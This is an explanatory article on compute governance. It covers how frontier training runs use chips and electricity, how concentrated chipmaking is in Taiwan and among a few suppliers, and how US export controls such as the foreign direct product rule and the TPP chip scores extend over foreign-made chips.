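# Compute concentration and AI governance: chips, electricity and who can enforce rules over frontier training

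## What computing power is and what enforcing a rule requires

Computing power, or compute, means both the capacity to carry out calculations and the chips that provide it. Companies use compute to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and then to run them for customers. Frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, takes the most compute, and only a few companies can make the chips for it or house them in data centres with enough electricity. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by counting, licensing, subsidising or withholding this hardware. Because so few companies can supply it, some governments and companies can in practice permit or stop frontier training, while other governments have laws about the same models but no easy way to enforce them.

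### How a training run uses chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model batches of text and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token. The software then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch.

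Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the computing work needed to train it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The *Estimation* notes from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, give a rule of thumb that each parameter requires about two operations per token on the forward pass through the model and four on the backward pass. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 23.4 billion active parameters, meaning those used for any one token, and 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually longest phase. Reflection then ran 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software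 reinforces what worked.

Beam is a modest model by frontier standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, though developers often keep their figures private. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times Beam's pretraining. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit of AI hardware, would need almost 40,000 years for a run of that size, so developers split the work over as many chips as they can get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading machines hold more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars in hardware alone.

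After each batch, the chips have to pool their proposed changes to the model before any of them can continue, so in the standard method one broken chip halts all the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, with 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The paper's remedy is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own full copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Distance also slows training, because a signal between chips in different data-centre buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. These constraints favour keeping a run on one site or a few neighbouring ones, with the chips busy day and night for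 months.

Training software regularly saves the model's state in a checkpoint so that training can resume after a failure. An official who orders the power off therefore only pauses the run. If the developer keeps a copy of the checkpoint and can find comparable chips elsewhere, it can resume the run there.

### The arithmetic of a large run

When the developer discloses nothing about the model, the hardware offers another route to the same total:

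**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

Take a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s (an illustration, not a description of how xAI trained it). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on training data with an appendix on hardware efficiency, gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format, which rounds to 10¹⁵. No developer gets that much in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical share for large runs at 30 to 50%, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for Meta's training on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40%:

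5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The number of days depends a lot on the share of peak speed achieved, from 193 at 30% to 116 at 50%. It also counts only productive time, so if failures and restarts take up a fifth of the calendar time, as in Meta's improved system, 145 days become about 180. NVIDIA advertises a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the same chip and format, but that figure assumes a shortcut for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. A rule that referred to "peak speed" without specifying which figure applies would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

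The same chip count also determines how much power the run needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip and about 140 megawatts for the whole run. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its list of GPU clusters use a higher cooling factor of 1.14, which gives 145 megawatts. At either figure, the site uses more power than 100,000 American homes.

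### What outsiders can and cannot observe

A chip's peak speed is on its specification sheet. Power and the number of chips are harder to establish, but researchers now estimate both without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its staff measure chillers and cooling towers on satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use. They combine this with permits, company statements and what they know of the chips on sale. The method can also be used on sites in other countries. A November 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The method is still new, though, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out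 that Epoch AI's published version does not explain how to analyse the images.

Satellite images don't show what a data centre's machines are used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, on a data centre in Nebraska, estimates 237 megawatts for the computing equipment and chips equal to 199,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, that hardware could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. The entry doesn't establish whether it has ever done so, and marks even the identity of the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The hardware may be serving customers instead. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models to answer requests), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders can therefore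 use the formula only to calculate an upper limit on the training a site could have done, because only the operators know the share of peak, the dates of a run and the number of chips assigned to it.

A data-centre operator is better placed to tell what a customer is using chips for. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues list what operators can see without reading a customer's data: how many chips of which type the customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Inference needs constant traffic with users, whereas training mostly draws on data stored on site, so the traffic pattern alone gives a fair hint of which one the customer is doing.

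The gap between these vantage points matters because legal duties often begin at a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI gives its best estimates a threefold margin of error in either direction, mid-quality ones a tenfold margin, and those that rest on guesses about hardware and duration a margin of about thirtyfold. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the last group. An outside estimate of 10²⁶ with a tenfold margin is consistent with a true value anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. Such an estimate is enough to justify an inquiry but probably not to prove a violation.

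### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), contains the standard version of the argument that compute is the right target for AI governance. They credit a 2018 paper by Hwang as an early forerunner, but later work mostly starts from theirs. They argue that compute is unusually governable compared with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say in their summary of the paper that it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

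*Detectability* comes from size. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described machines with tens of thousands of chips that used up to dozens of megawatts. Sites have since grown, which strengthens their point. Epoch AI puts the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts. Sastry and colleagues also noted that sites could be disguised or built underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it holds. Spreading training over many smaller sites would make it even harder to detect.

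*Excludability* means that someone can keep others from using a thing. A chip can do only one party's work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off any user, if necessary by unplugging the network or the power. A published algorithm, by contrast, stays available to everyone; the United States government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Excludability seems to matter most of the four properties for enforcement, because it is the only one that lets anyone block a use of computing power.

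Sastry and colleagues make their strongest claim about *quantifiability*, saying that people can easily measure, report and verify compute. This is largely right for hardware, because inspectors can count chips and published specifications give their speed. US export law can therefore sort chips by a performance score. But Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is no full standard for measuring the compute that went into a particular model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not always disclose or even track this compute, and that a developer near a legal limit could claim that it spread the work over several models or wasted much of it. Compute used after training also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some techniques reach frontier capabilities by using more compute on each answer, with no additional training.

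*Concentration* means that only a few companies operate at several steps of the supply chain: Nvidia designs chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Possession of the finished chips has also become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Suppliers have the most power before delivery, but once the chips are installed, whoever runs them decides who can use them.

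These properties give governments an opportunity, but they still need working tools to use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main policy instruments in this field assume their controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

### What enforcement takes

Suppose a legislature forbids training runs above some size without a safety plan. To enforce that rule against a particular run, an authority needs legal power over someone involved, knowledge of what is happening, and a sanction severe enough to change the decision.

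States usually claim legal power on one of three grounds: territory, nationality or access to a market. A state has power over what is inside its territory, so a data centre in Tennessee falls under Tennessee and United States law even if its owner and customers are foreign. Nationality allows a state to bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Since October 2022, for example, US export rules have required American citizens to get a licence before they help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they live in China. The European Union's AI Act uses market access. It places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including one that did all its training in Texas.

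These grounds differ in how much they help a government during a training run. If the building and machines are on its territory, police can enter and a court can seal them. Nationality is useful as long as the company keeps people or assets within the state's reach. A government that relies on market access can punish a developer by shutting it out, but the developer may give up that market, and it may not plan to sell the model for months, by which time the training is over.

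Compute is supposed to make it easier to know when someone breaks a rule. Sastry and colleagues observe that authorities can penalise a violation only if they learn of it, and therefore propose that cloud companies and developers report large uses of compute. Timing matters as much as accuracy. The run in the example lasts 145 days, so an inspector who hears of it in the sixth month finds a finished model, which its owner can copy at almost no cost.

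The effect of a sanction depends on the budget of the company that bears it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. A $1 million fine would be 0.002% of that. Losing chips, electricity or access to a large market would hurt far more, but the authority that wrote the rule often cannot impose any of these. Heim and colleagues argue that penalties after the fact are the wrong instrument for harms so large that nobody could pay for them, and that intervention has to come before the harm.

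Who can stop a run is therefore a separate question from who has a legal duty concerning it. A *controlling actor* is a company or state that could in practice permit, prevent or halt a training run. A *compliance obligation* is a legal duty, which an authority can enforce against the actor who bears it, about how frontier models are trained or used. In the example, the controlling actors include the operator of the 100,000 chips, the company that supplies the 140 megawatts, and the state where the building stands. The developer is also one, since it can halt its own run. A law about models would most naturally place the obligation on the developer.

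The company that trains a model often doesn't hold the chips, because developers rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and lease the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a law on frontier training binds only the developer, the company that holds the chips can keep them running during the developer's violation without breaking the law.

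## Where advanced AI chips are made and how hard the makers are to replace

The cloud companies that rent chips to developers depend on manufacturers, most of them outside the United States. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea jointly produce advanced AI chips. These are data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under export controls. Some production steps are chokepoints, where so few companies can do the work that one of them, or its government, can stop every later step. Their power depends on how soon another company could take over the work.

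### From design to server

Nvidia designed the H100 in California and has no chip factory of its own. Its engineers used specialised software to turn a description of the circuits into a pattern for each layer of the chip. Three companies sell 74% of such software, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that measures how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is, with values as of July 2026. According to the same paper, a single firm, evidently Nvidia, has about 86% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run models. American firms lead in chip design generally. They earned 72% of the 2022 revenue of companies that design chips without manufacturing them, according to US Commerce Department figures cited by Tung (2026) in *Taiwan at the Core*, a reference book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore.

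A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch or fill the marked areas. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. Other equipment has more suppliers, but according to Akimitsu, five firms still account for 70% of all fab equipment and five for 90% of blank wafers.

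Nvidia pays TSMC of Taiwan to run this process. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and the Taipei Times (2025) reports that it also supplies AMD and most other accelerator companies. The newspaper cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that TSMC would have about 73% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2026. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) expects 44% for the same year because he uses a broader definition of the industry that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Both percentages cover all kinds of chips, including those for cars and phones, so TSMC's share of AI accelerators must be well above either.

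An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it, and the largest of the three has about 57% of the market. Taiwan can't easily make up a shortfall. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, notes that memory fell from 11.8% of Taiwan's chip output in 2014 to 3% in 2025, which leaves the island heavily dependent on Korea. Supply is already tight, and in October 2026 DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix expected memory shortages to last for years.

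Advanced packaging joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon, with wiring fine enough to carry thousands of connections between them. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the advanced packaging market at 90%. A shortage of packaging delays accelerators just as a shortage of processors does, and TSMC has been expanding capacity for both. Zeng reports monthly targets of 125,000 wafers for CoWoS and 165,000 for the 3-nanometre manufacturing process.

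Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on circuit boards and build them into servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. Many of these companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Pegatron, are Taiwanese, but they have plants in several countries. Server assembly is probably the easiest of these steps to move, because it doesn't require EUV machines or depend on any one supplier's process.

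### Measuring the concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to compare markets of this kind. They square each company's market share in percent and add up the results:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each score 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. For HBM, Akimitsu reports 57% for the largest supplier and an index of 4,174, which fits if the other two suppliers hold 22% and 21%:

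57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, in this case about 2.4. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's values are as follows:

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
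| Chip-design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| HBM | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that the AI supply chain becomes more concentrated closer to its physical inputs, where antitrust authorities have the least power. A merger review can't create a second supplier of EUV lithography machines, so governments turn to export controls and subsidies.

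The upper end of this table is better supported than the lower end. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models, so it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The table also mixes companies with countries. Chinese gallium producers may compete with each other, but the Chinese government can still control exports from all of them, as it did when it required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

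Akimitsu also points out that a government controlling an essential input with a tiny share of a product's cost gets far more leverage from refusing to sell it than from raising its price. This applies to the whole chain. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. If gallium were 0.01% of the cost of a chip, for example, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.01%. But a manufacturer who can't get any gallium can't make the part that needs it.

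### How much leading-edge chipmaking is in Taiwan

Akimitsu gives no index for wafer fabrication and says only that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic (processors, as opposed to memory). The paper lists this among its 2025 market figures but credits it to a 2021 study. The figure is very common in discussions of Taiwan, and most people who repeat it seem not to realise how old it is.

A two-page summary of work by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), put 92% of manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. The chart behind these figures appears in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2021) and is attributed to BCG's analysis of a fab database kept by the industry association SEMI. The regional shares in the full report (Varadarajan, Goodrich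 and Yinug, 2021) are for 2019. Chips below 10 nanometres then made up only 2% of the world's capacity, so a few new production lines could change the split considerably.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* cites an industry association's count for 2022, which put 69% of chipmaking below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 31% in South Korea. The United States' share was zero, partly because of how processes are labelled. Intel had renamed an improved 10-nanometre process "Intel 7", but the count still classed it as 10 nanometres. The OECD points out that below about 16 nanometres, the names of manufacturing generations reflect architecture and marketing more than any measured dimension.

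Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity depends on which processes are counted. Semiconductor Digest reports that the research firm TrendForce gave Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16 nanometres and below in 2023, and nearly 80% for processes that use EUV. Tung cites lower forecasts of 61% for 6 nanometres and below in 2029, from a Taiwanese research institute, and about 56% for advanced processes in 2030, from TrendForce. The current share must lie between these counts and forecasts, so about two-thirds is a reasonable figure for advanced capacity in 2026, and perhaps three-quarters for EUV processes. AI accelerators depend on Taiwan more than these shares suggest, because much of the capacity in South Korea and the United States makes processors for phones and personal computers.

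### Why new makers arrive slowly

The ten largest semiconductor companies have only about half of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to the OECD, but far fewer companies can make the most advanced chips. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale. Two large foundries, UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States, had decided not to try.

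Cost is the most obvious reason the makers are hard to replace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* gives an older estimate that building and running a state-of-the-art fab for ten years costs $10 billion to $40 billion, and about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. The Chamber attributes 40 to 70% of the cost difference between countries to government incentives, which implies that a government willing to pay could remove much of that gap.

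Money buys a building and machines, but the owner still has to reach a good yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Large chips make this harder, since a single speck of dust or misplaced atom layer can ruin one, and a larger chip is more likely to contain such a defect. In the simplest model,

**yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)**

The H100's processor covers about 8 square centimetres. If yield, the share of chips that work, is estimated as e^(−area × defect density), 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 45%. At 0.3 defects the yield drops to 9%, so a newcomer with that defect rate would need five times as many wafers for the same number of good chips. Real yields are better because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off, but more defects still lower them. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would yield 74% even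 at the higher defect rate, so a foundry can make good phone chips well before it can make large AI processors at a tolerable cost.

Engineers lower the defect rate by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps. They pick up much of this knowledge on the job and can't fully write it down. Tung says that TSMC's foreign fabs still rely heavily on methods developed in Taiwan, where the company plans to concentrate nearly 7,000 research staff. As a Taiwanese diplomat he has an interest in saying so, but his claim is supported by Intel's history, since Intel fell behind despite having money, machines and decades of experience. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, blames some 15 years of leadership without a technical background, according to *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性* (何, 2026).

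A newcomer also has to buy EUV machines from ASML and much of its other equipment from a few American and Japanese firms. TSMC depends on these suppliers too. Tung reports that Taiwan imported more than $2.3 billion worth of American chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2025. This dependence on American equipment gives the US leverage over a Taiwanese foundry through the foreign direct product rule, which applies export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Customers also can't switch foundries quickly. Engineers fit a design to one foundry's process, so to move it they have to redo much of the layout and test it again.

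### The plants outside Taiwan

The US government has tried to bring fabs to the country with tariffs and with subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In a January 2026 agreement described by Tung, it lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and promised favourable treatment under any future chip tariff. In return, Taiwan committed to up to $250 billion of investment by its companies and to credit guarantees supporting up to $250 billion more.

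TSMC's site in Arizona is the largest result so far. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) lists six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. The first fab had just begun mass production in March 2025, and the second and third were due to follow between 2026 and 2028, according to *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025). Arizona also gets new technology later than Taiwan. TSMC scheduled 2-nanometre production in Taiwan for the end of 2025, and Tung doesn't expect it in Arizona until around 2030. He describes the gap of one to two generations as deliberate. Taiwan's economics ministry estimates that in 2030 the island will still have about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity and the United States 15%, which would mean the American fabs could replace less than a fifth of TSMC's advanced capacity in Taiwan.

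Forecasts for all American fabs together vary more. Tung cites a forecast of 16% of world capacity at 6 nanometres and below in 2029, TrendForce expected 22% of advanced capacity by 2030, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032. The forecasts use different cut-offs and include announced plants that companies may still delay.

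Packaging has moved less than wafer fabrication. TrendForce lists the two planned Arizona packaging plants without an opening date, and TSMC, which accounts for 90% of CoWoS, still does most of that work in Taiwan. Until comparable packaging runs in the United States, AI processors made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific before anyone can use them, so a fab without packaging is of limited use to a government that wants a supply chain on its own territory.

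Intel and Samsung have narrowed the technical gap with TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had products from 2-nanometre-class processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it expected the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip only in the third. The products were Intel's Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's Exynos 2600, a phone processor. Both are much smaller than a data-centre accelerator, so they don't show that either company could make Nvidia's chips at an acceptable yield. Even so, according to January 2026 headlines in DIGITIMES's *TSMC updates* (2026), Tesla is dividing production of its AI5 chip between TSMC and Samsung, and Nvidia reportedly plans to move some production to Intel in 2028.

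In Japan, the state-backed company Rapidus produced its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and has scheduled mass production for 2027. It will have to raise the share of working chips it produces without an earlier generation of its own to learn from. TSMC's Japanese fabs mainly serve carmakers and makers of image sensors. A second fab is due to add 6- to 7-nanometre processes in 2027, still several generations behind Taiwan. In the forecast that Tung cites, Japan has 7% of capacity at 6 nanometres and below in 2029, and China has 1%.

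### A foundry that runs on imported gas

Whoever supplies Taiwan's fuel, or can block the ships that carry it, also has some power over its fabs. The following figures are from Kevin Li, writing for the Atlantic Council early in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Taiwan imported 95% of its energy in 2025. Natural gas produced nearly 48% of its electricity, up from around 17% in 2006, after the government cut back coal and closed the last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Taiwan imports the gas by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG), about a third of it from Qatar, and keeps only 11 days' worth in reserve. TSMC alone uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity.

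When Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar could no longer export its gas, so Taiwan bought replacement cargoes from Australia and the United States, among others. By early April the economics minister had an assurance of full support from an unnamed major producer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from ‘major’ country*. The state oil company also announced an American contract for 1.2 million tonnes of LNG a year. The government began the paperwork to restart two nuclear plants, which reversed a central policy of the ruling party and had the support of the chip industry's association, according to VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG*. The association asked for strategic reserves of LNG and of helium, which fabs also need, and described the disruption as visible but under control. When the conflict spread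 to the Red Sea in July, the government brought forward its winter fuel planning, though Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, found domestic supply stable.

The fabs seem to have come through with little disruption. In October the association forecast that chip output would reach NT$9.1 trillion in 2026, up 40.9% from the year before, DIGITIMES reports. Higher prices account for some of that growth, but such a large increase would be unlikely if the fabs had stopped for long. The association still asked for stable power when it gave the forecast.

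Gelsinger warned in July of a worse case, in which China cuts off Taiwan's energy completely. He said the economic damage would exceed that of the Great Depression, and that a fab that has stopped usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs rejected this as inaccurate or excessively speculative. In a reply reported in 聯合新聞網's *季辛格指中國大陸若切斷台灣能源 全球經濟比大蕭條還慘…經部回應了*, it said that oil and gas stocks are above the legal minimum, that imports come from many sources and that the grid had more than 10% spare capacity on 342 days of 2025. It added that in 25 years of earthquakes and typhoons, almost no chip factory had to stop for more than a day.

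That record is impressive, and the ministry had another success during the war, but neither is much evidence of what would happen in a blockade. An earthquake leaves the ports open, and during the war ships could still bring Taiwan gas from elsewhere. TSMC might survive a loss of gas alone, because the other half of Taiwan's electricity generation is about five times what the company uses and the government could ration everyone else. But a blockade would also stop coal deliveries. China could therefore halt the world's main source of AI chips without any legal authority over TSMC, although it couldn't choose which customers to deprive. Data centres would keep using the chips they already had, so a blockade would first affect plans for new sites and larger training runs.

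### What a foundry can observe

TSMC, by contrast, can choose among its customers, and it has good information for doing so. It receives the complete layout of a chip as a data file, makes the printing masks from it and counts every wafer. Its engineers can see how large the chip is and how much of it consists of arithmetic units, and if TSMC also packages the chip, they know how much HBM goes with it. From this they can recognise a powerful AI accelerator and estimate how many a customer will get.

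TSMC knows who placed each order, but the customer can be a front for someone else. TSMC has found that chips it made for another company ended up with Huawei, which it is not allowed to supply. It knows far less about what happens to chips after delivery. Nvidia sells the accelerators to server makers and cloud companies, which rent them to developers, and none of these has to tell TSMC what the chips are for.

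TSMC also cannot identify a training run from the size of an order. At about 60 processors to a wafer and the 45% yield of the earlier example, 100,000 H100s take about 3,700 wafers. That is equivalent to a little over 2% of TSMC's monthly target for 3-nanometre wafers, although the H100 uses an older process. TSMC could refuse Nvidia's order, but that would hold up every developer that relies on Nvidia. It cannot single out the chips that one developer will use to break a rule, because when the wafers leave the fab, nobody may have decided yet who will rent the chips.

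## How export law gives a few governments reach over chips

TSMC has little reason of its own to turn away a paying customer, but a government can forbid it to fill an order. The United States does this through export law, even when the chips are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

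### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient. Most American goods don't need one. To find out whether a product needs a licence, the exporter looks up its classification on BIS's control list and checks it against the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei. Exporters need a licence to send them many goods that other buyers could get without one.

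BIS publishes how it will treat each kind of licence application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good reason, whereas case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. It can also approve an application with conditions. An exporter that breaks those conditions, or exports without applying for a required licence, risks heavy penalties. The duty to apply still applies after a chip's first sale, so a company in Singapore that sends an Nvidia server on to China needs a US licence just as Nvidia would.

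### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a cloud company in Shanghai buys it. None of the three is American. The United States claims power over the sale through the foreign direct product rule, which applies if the answers to three questions all point the same way:

1. *How did TSMC make the chip?* The rule covers the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers anything from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a major component which is. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American machine can be enough. TSMC's fabs have many.
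2. *What kind of chip is it?* It has to be on the list of products the rule covers, which in this case means that it is fast enough for entry 3A090.
3. *Where is it going?* China is a covered destination. So are a number of other countries, and so is a buyer elsewhere whose parent company has its headquarters in China.

The chip is now subject to US export rules. Whether it needs a licence depends on a separate check of its classification, destination, user and use (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). An advanced AI chip going from Taiwan to Shanghai does need one, and whoever sends it must apply to BIS. The applicant is TSMC if it ships directly to the buyer, or the British designer if it takes delivery and sends the chip on.

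The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several versions of the rule, some of which apply only to named companies. A BIS table lists the inputs, products and recipients that each version covers. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the version for Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. This is probably the best evidence that the rule works on a foreign company. TSMC's managers live in Taiwan, mostly out of reach of American courts, but its fabs can't run for long without American machines, spare parts and servicing, which BIS can cut off.

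The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the rule, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), to more chipmaking machines built abroad. These include machines with an essential part, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the law firm Covington describes the change as an expansion of US jurisdiction over goods made outside the country. The same rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which gave the US government some control over sales by SK Hynix and Samsung.

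BIS went further in guidance it issued in May 2025. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), the agency says that any chip in entry 3A090 designed by a Chinese company is probably subject to US law, even if a Chinese fab made it, and warns that using one without authorisation may break that law. The guidance mostly affects Huawei's chances of selling chips abroad, because a Chinese cloud company can ignore it but a bank or carmaker with American business has to take it seriously.

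### How the rules score a chip

Officials needed a measure of speed that exporters could work out from a specification sheet. They use total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

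989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same (1,979 × 8). If the scores for different bit lengths differ, BIS uses the highest. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed only for longer, slower numbers. BIS also excludes the extra speed a chip gains from a shortcut for calculations with many zeros, so the score uses the chip's ordinary speed, not the one NVIDIA advertises.

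The main control covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. A manufacturer could try to avoid this limit by selling many small chips to be used together, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also divides a chip's TPP by the area of its processor in square millimetres. The H100 scores about 19 on this second measure, and the strictest limit covers any chip that scores at least 5.92 and has a TPP of at least 1,600. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced these limits to replace an earlier definition that Nvidia had designed chips to avoid.

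TPP measures a chip's capacity, and a developer can use the same chip to train a frontier model, serve a chatbot or forecast the weather. Export law therefore has no equivalent of a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins. But since 2022 exporters have needed a licence for chips that they know will go into a supercomputer in China, even chips slow enough to escape the other controls. In 2025 John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, claimed that Tencent had probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on more than enough of Nvidia's slower H20 chips to count as a supercomputer under this rule, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports. If he was right, the control failed because nobody who could have applied it knew, or admitted to knowing, how many chips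 would end up in one machine.

### What the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control themselves

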